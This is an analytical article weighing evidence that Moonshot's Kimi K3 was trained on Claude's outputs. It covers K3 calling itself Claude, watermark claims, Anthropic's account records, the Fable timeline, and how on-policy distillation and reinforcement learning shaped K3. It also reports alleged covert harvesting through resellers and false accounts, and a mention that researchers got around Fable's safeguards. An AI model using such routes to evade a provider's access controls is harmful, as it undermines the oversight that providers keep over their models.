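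Claude Opus 4.5 also can't reliably state its own identifier without a system prompt, which is unsurprising because Anthropic collected most of its training text before it had a public name. K3 came out eight months after Opus 4.5. By then the identifier had spread across documentation, forums and code, so a model trained in 2026 could easily be more accurate about Opus 4.5's name than Opus 4.5 itself.

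One detail still favours API records as the source. K3 reportedly gave identifiers of this kind only for Claude, although OpenAI also publishes dated identifiers for its models. If K3 had learned them only from public documentation, we might expect it to give some of OpenAI's too. But the wording of the prefill matters, because a prefill that had already led K3 to answer as Claude would naturally bring out a Claude identifier. The best control would be a model from the same months whose developer is known not to have used Claude's API records, tested with the same prefills.

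Testers could also look for mistakes that occur only in public sources. APIYI's example of an API response gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an identifier dated 14 May 2025, while Claude's website gave 29 September. A model that repeated the May date would probably have learned it from a web page, because a real API response would contain the correct date.

The first claim, that K3's training data included text written by Claude, is almost certainly true even without these tests, because such text is common on the web. K3's persistent use of Claude's name and its knowledge of exact identifiers support a stronger claim, that the data included more of Claude's text than a typical web crawl would contain. This is likely but less certain, because nobody has measured how often a model trained on the same web pages, and given little training on its own name, would call itself Claude.

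### Did anyone find a watermark?

A watermark in K3 could have provided much better evidence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. He didn't say which Chinese models, whose watermarks they contained, or how anyone had detected them, and no technical details appear to have followed.

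If Bessent meant a watermark that a secret key can detect, he more likely meant Google's than Anthropic's, which Anthropic announced only after K3's launch. A Google watermark in a Chinese model would be evidence that the model was trained on Gemini's text, but it would not show whether the model was also trained on Claude's. Bessent may also have used the word loosely for any recognisable trace, such as K3 calling itself Claude. In that case, his statement only repeats the identity evidence.

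The government could support the claim without revealing a watermark key by naming the lab whose watermark it found, saying how much of K3's text it tested, and reporting how often the same test flagged models that had not been trained on the marked text. This matters because officials were considering penalties. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Bessent as saying that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies, "will be on the table".

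### Did Moonshot train on Claude deliberately?

K3's answers can't show whether its developers meant to train it on Claude's outputs. Datasets of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, often with no clear account of who generated them. Moonshot's staff could have deliberately chosen one of these for Claude's answers, without ever opening a Claude account, or they could have downloaded a large mixture without checking which models had written it. K3's answers could look the same in either case.

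Most of the evidence of intent therefore comes from Anthropic's account records. Anthropic first accused Moonshot in February, nearly five months before K3's launch, so it didn't invent the accusation to explain how good K3 was. In its September report, Anthropic attributes many more exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, when K3 was probably late in its training. According to 林, Anthropic also says Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning from some of the forwarded conversations and used it for training.

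Anthropic hasn't published the records behind its accusation, and it competes with Moonshot. But *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. In July, according to Axios, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. Greenblatt also tested K3's reasoning, which seemed closer to that of OpenAI's models than to Claude's.

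OpenAI's accusation makes it more plausible that Moonshot deliberately collects rivals' outputs. It is only indirect evidence about Claude, though, because OpenAI can see requests to its own models but not to Anthropic's. If OpenAI and Anthropic are both right, K3 learned from at least GPT and Claude, and some of the traits that people attribute to Claude might have come from GPT.

Moonshot has not rebutted Anthropic's account in detail. According to 林, the company declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report. That isn't an admission, since companies facing possible sanctions often decline to comment.

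The Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations about K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The American research centre that translated the statement describes it as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations. The ministry says they "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis. It also says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models for their own research and training, but it names none of them.

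The ministry is right that the American officials had published little evidence by then. Its point about American companies concerns fairness, not what Moonshot did. It may even weaken the denial a little, because if distilling rivals is as common as the ministry says, it would be surprising if Moonshot had abstained. The White House doesn't object to all distillation either. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "legitimate AI distillation" is vital to open innovation, and he criticised only covert distillation on an industrial scale.

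Moonshot probably trained K3 on Claude's outputs deliberately. Anthropic made a specific accusation against Moonshot before K3 existed and later repeated it with larger figures. OpenAI has since joined the accusation, and Moonshot's models kept calling themselves Claude. However, nobody outside these companies can check the records, and the records could show only that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs, not that it trained K3 on them.

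### Was Fable the source?

On 22 July, Kratsios made a much more specific claim, accusing Moonshot of targeting Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House also alleged improper use of Nvidia chips.

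Shen reported that researchers soon objected to the lack of evidence, and a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, mocked the timeline that the accusation implied. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, quotes him as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (the American reports date the launch to 16 July). He said Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in about 15 days, which would be a Guinness World Record. The Commerce Ministry also pointed to the short interval between American and Chinese releases.

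Xia's is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, because pretraining a model of this size takes far longer than two weeks, and so does most of the training that follows. But the argument doesn't rule out a smaller role for Fable. At the average rate Anthropic reports for Moonshot, about 250,000 exchanges a day, 15 days would yield 3.75 million exchanges, three times the number of examples in the OpenThoughts dataset. A lab could add some of these near the end of post-training. In the experiments on the transfer of names, 1,000 answers were enough to change what a model called itself.

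Moonshot may also have had access to Fable for more than 15 days. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), published on the day of the launch, says the US government had temporarily imposed export controls on Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. It seems unlikely that all of this happened between 1 July and 16 July, so some people may have had access to Fable earlier. Export controls would have made it harder for a Chinese company to use the model, but it might have got around them through the resellers and false accounts that Anthropic describes.

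The public evidence linking K3 to Claude points mostly to models older than Fable. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Kimi K2.5 was calling itself Claude in March, before Fable's release. The identifier that K3 produced belongs to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. According to 林, the great majority of the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude went to Opus models. This doesn't rule out Fable, because a model can learn from several versions of Claude and name only the ones that appear most often online. But Fable isn't needed to explain anything publicly known about K3.

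Behavioural attribution would have trouble showing which Claude model, if any, K3 learned from. Outsiders can use K3's published weights to measure how well it predicts each Claude model's text, but Anthropic's models probably write in similar ways and share much of their training. ATLAS identifies only a model's family, and SCOUT did badly when the candidate teachers were closely related. Anthropic's records could show how many of Moonshot's requests went to Fable and on which dates, and the company could publish those totals without exposing any customer's conversations.

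The evidence that Fable was K3's main source is therefore weak, and the dates count against it. Moonshot may well have used some of Fable's outputs late in training, but Kratsios has published nothing that would let anyone confirm it.

### Does distillation explain K3's ability?

K3 is good enough that many people looked for a special explanation. Fortune reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. According to The Information, K3 came first, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, on a major coding leaderboard run by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

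The leaderboard result is some evidence for his view. A student model that only imitates its teacher's answers usually does somewhat worse than the teacher, so a model that beats Fable at a task has probably learned something from another source. But a student can overtake its teacher if the lab trains it further, and Arena's rankings are based on which result users preferred, which reflects only part of coding ability.

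Moonshot's technical report describes other sources of K3's ability. As Latent Space summarises it, the company changed the model's architecture and trained several specialist models by reinforcement learning, then combined them in K3 through a process called on-policy distillation. In this process the student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own probability for each token the student chose. Training then lowers the average of

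log q(w) − log p(w)

where q(w) is the student's probability for the token w and p(w) is the teacher's. If the student gives a token 60 per cent and the specialist gives it 10, the difference is log 6, or about 1.8, and training pushes the student away from that token.

Moonshot can do this with its own specialists because it has their probabilities, but it can't with Claude, since Anthropic doesn't supply probabilities for text that a customer submits. So the "distillation" in Moonshot's report differs from the kind that Kratsios alleges. But the report doesn't rule out that Moonshot trained the specialists on Claude's answers before it began reinforcement learning.

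That early role could matter a great deal. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, so the model learns little until it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves a type of task once in 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, it would get at least one reward on about 1 per cent of problems. If examples from Claude raised its success rate to 1 in 50, that share would rise to about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98^100). A modest number of examples could therefore save a lab a lot of time, even if the model later learned most of its skill from its own attempts.

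K3's size also helps explain its results. It has 2.8 trillion weights, though it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, previously the largest open model, has 1.6 trillion. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, a preliminary score placed K3 almost exactly on the trend for Chinese models, so its results don't need a special explanation such as the theft of Fable's abilities. But if Chinese labs have been distilling American models for years, distillation may have helped produce the trend.

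K3's weaknesses are just as hard to interpret. Axios reports that the British and American government institutes for testing AI found K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. One suggestion is that K3 learned from Fable, which refuses many hacking requests and so would have provided few examples. But K3 would show the same weakness if its developer had put less effort into cybersecurity or built a weaker model.

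The claim that learning from Claude explains K3's ability as a whole therefore has little support. Learning from Claude may well have helped, perhaps a lot in coding and tool use, but we can't tell how much from the public evidence. To find out, Moonshot would have to repeat the relevant training without Claude's text and compare the two models. It could do this with a smaller model at a fraction of the cost, although the effect might differ in size in K3.
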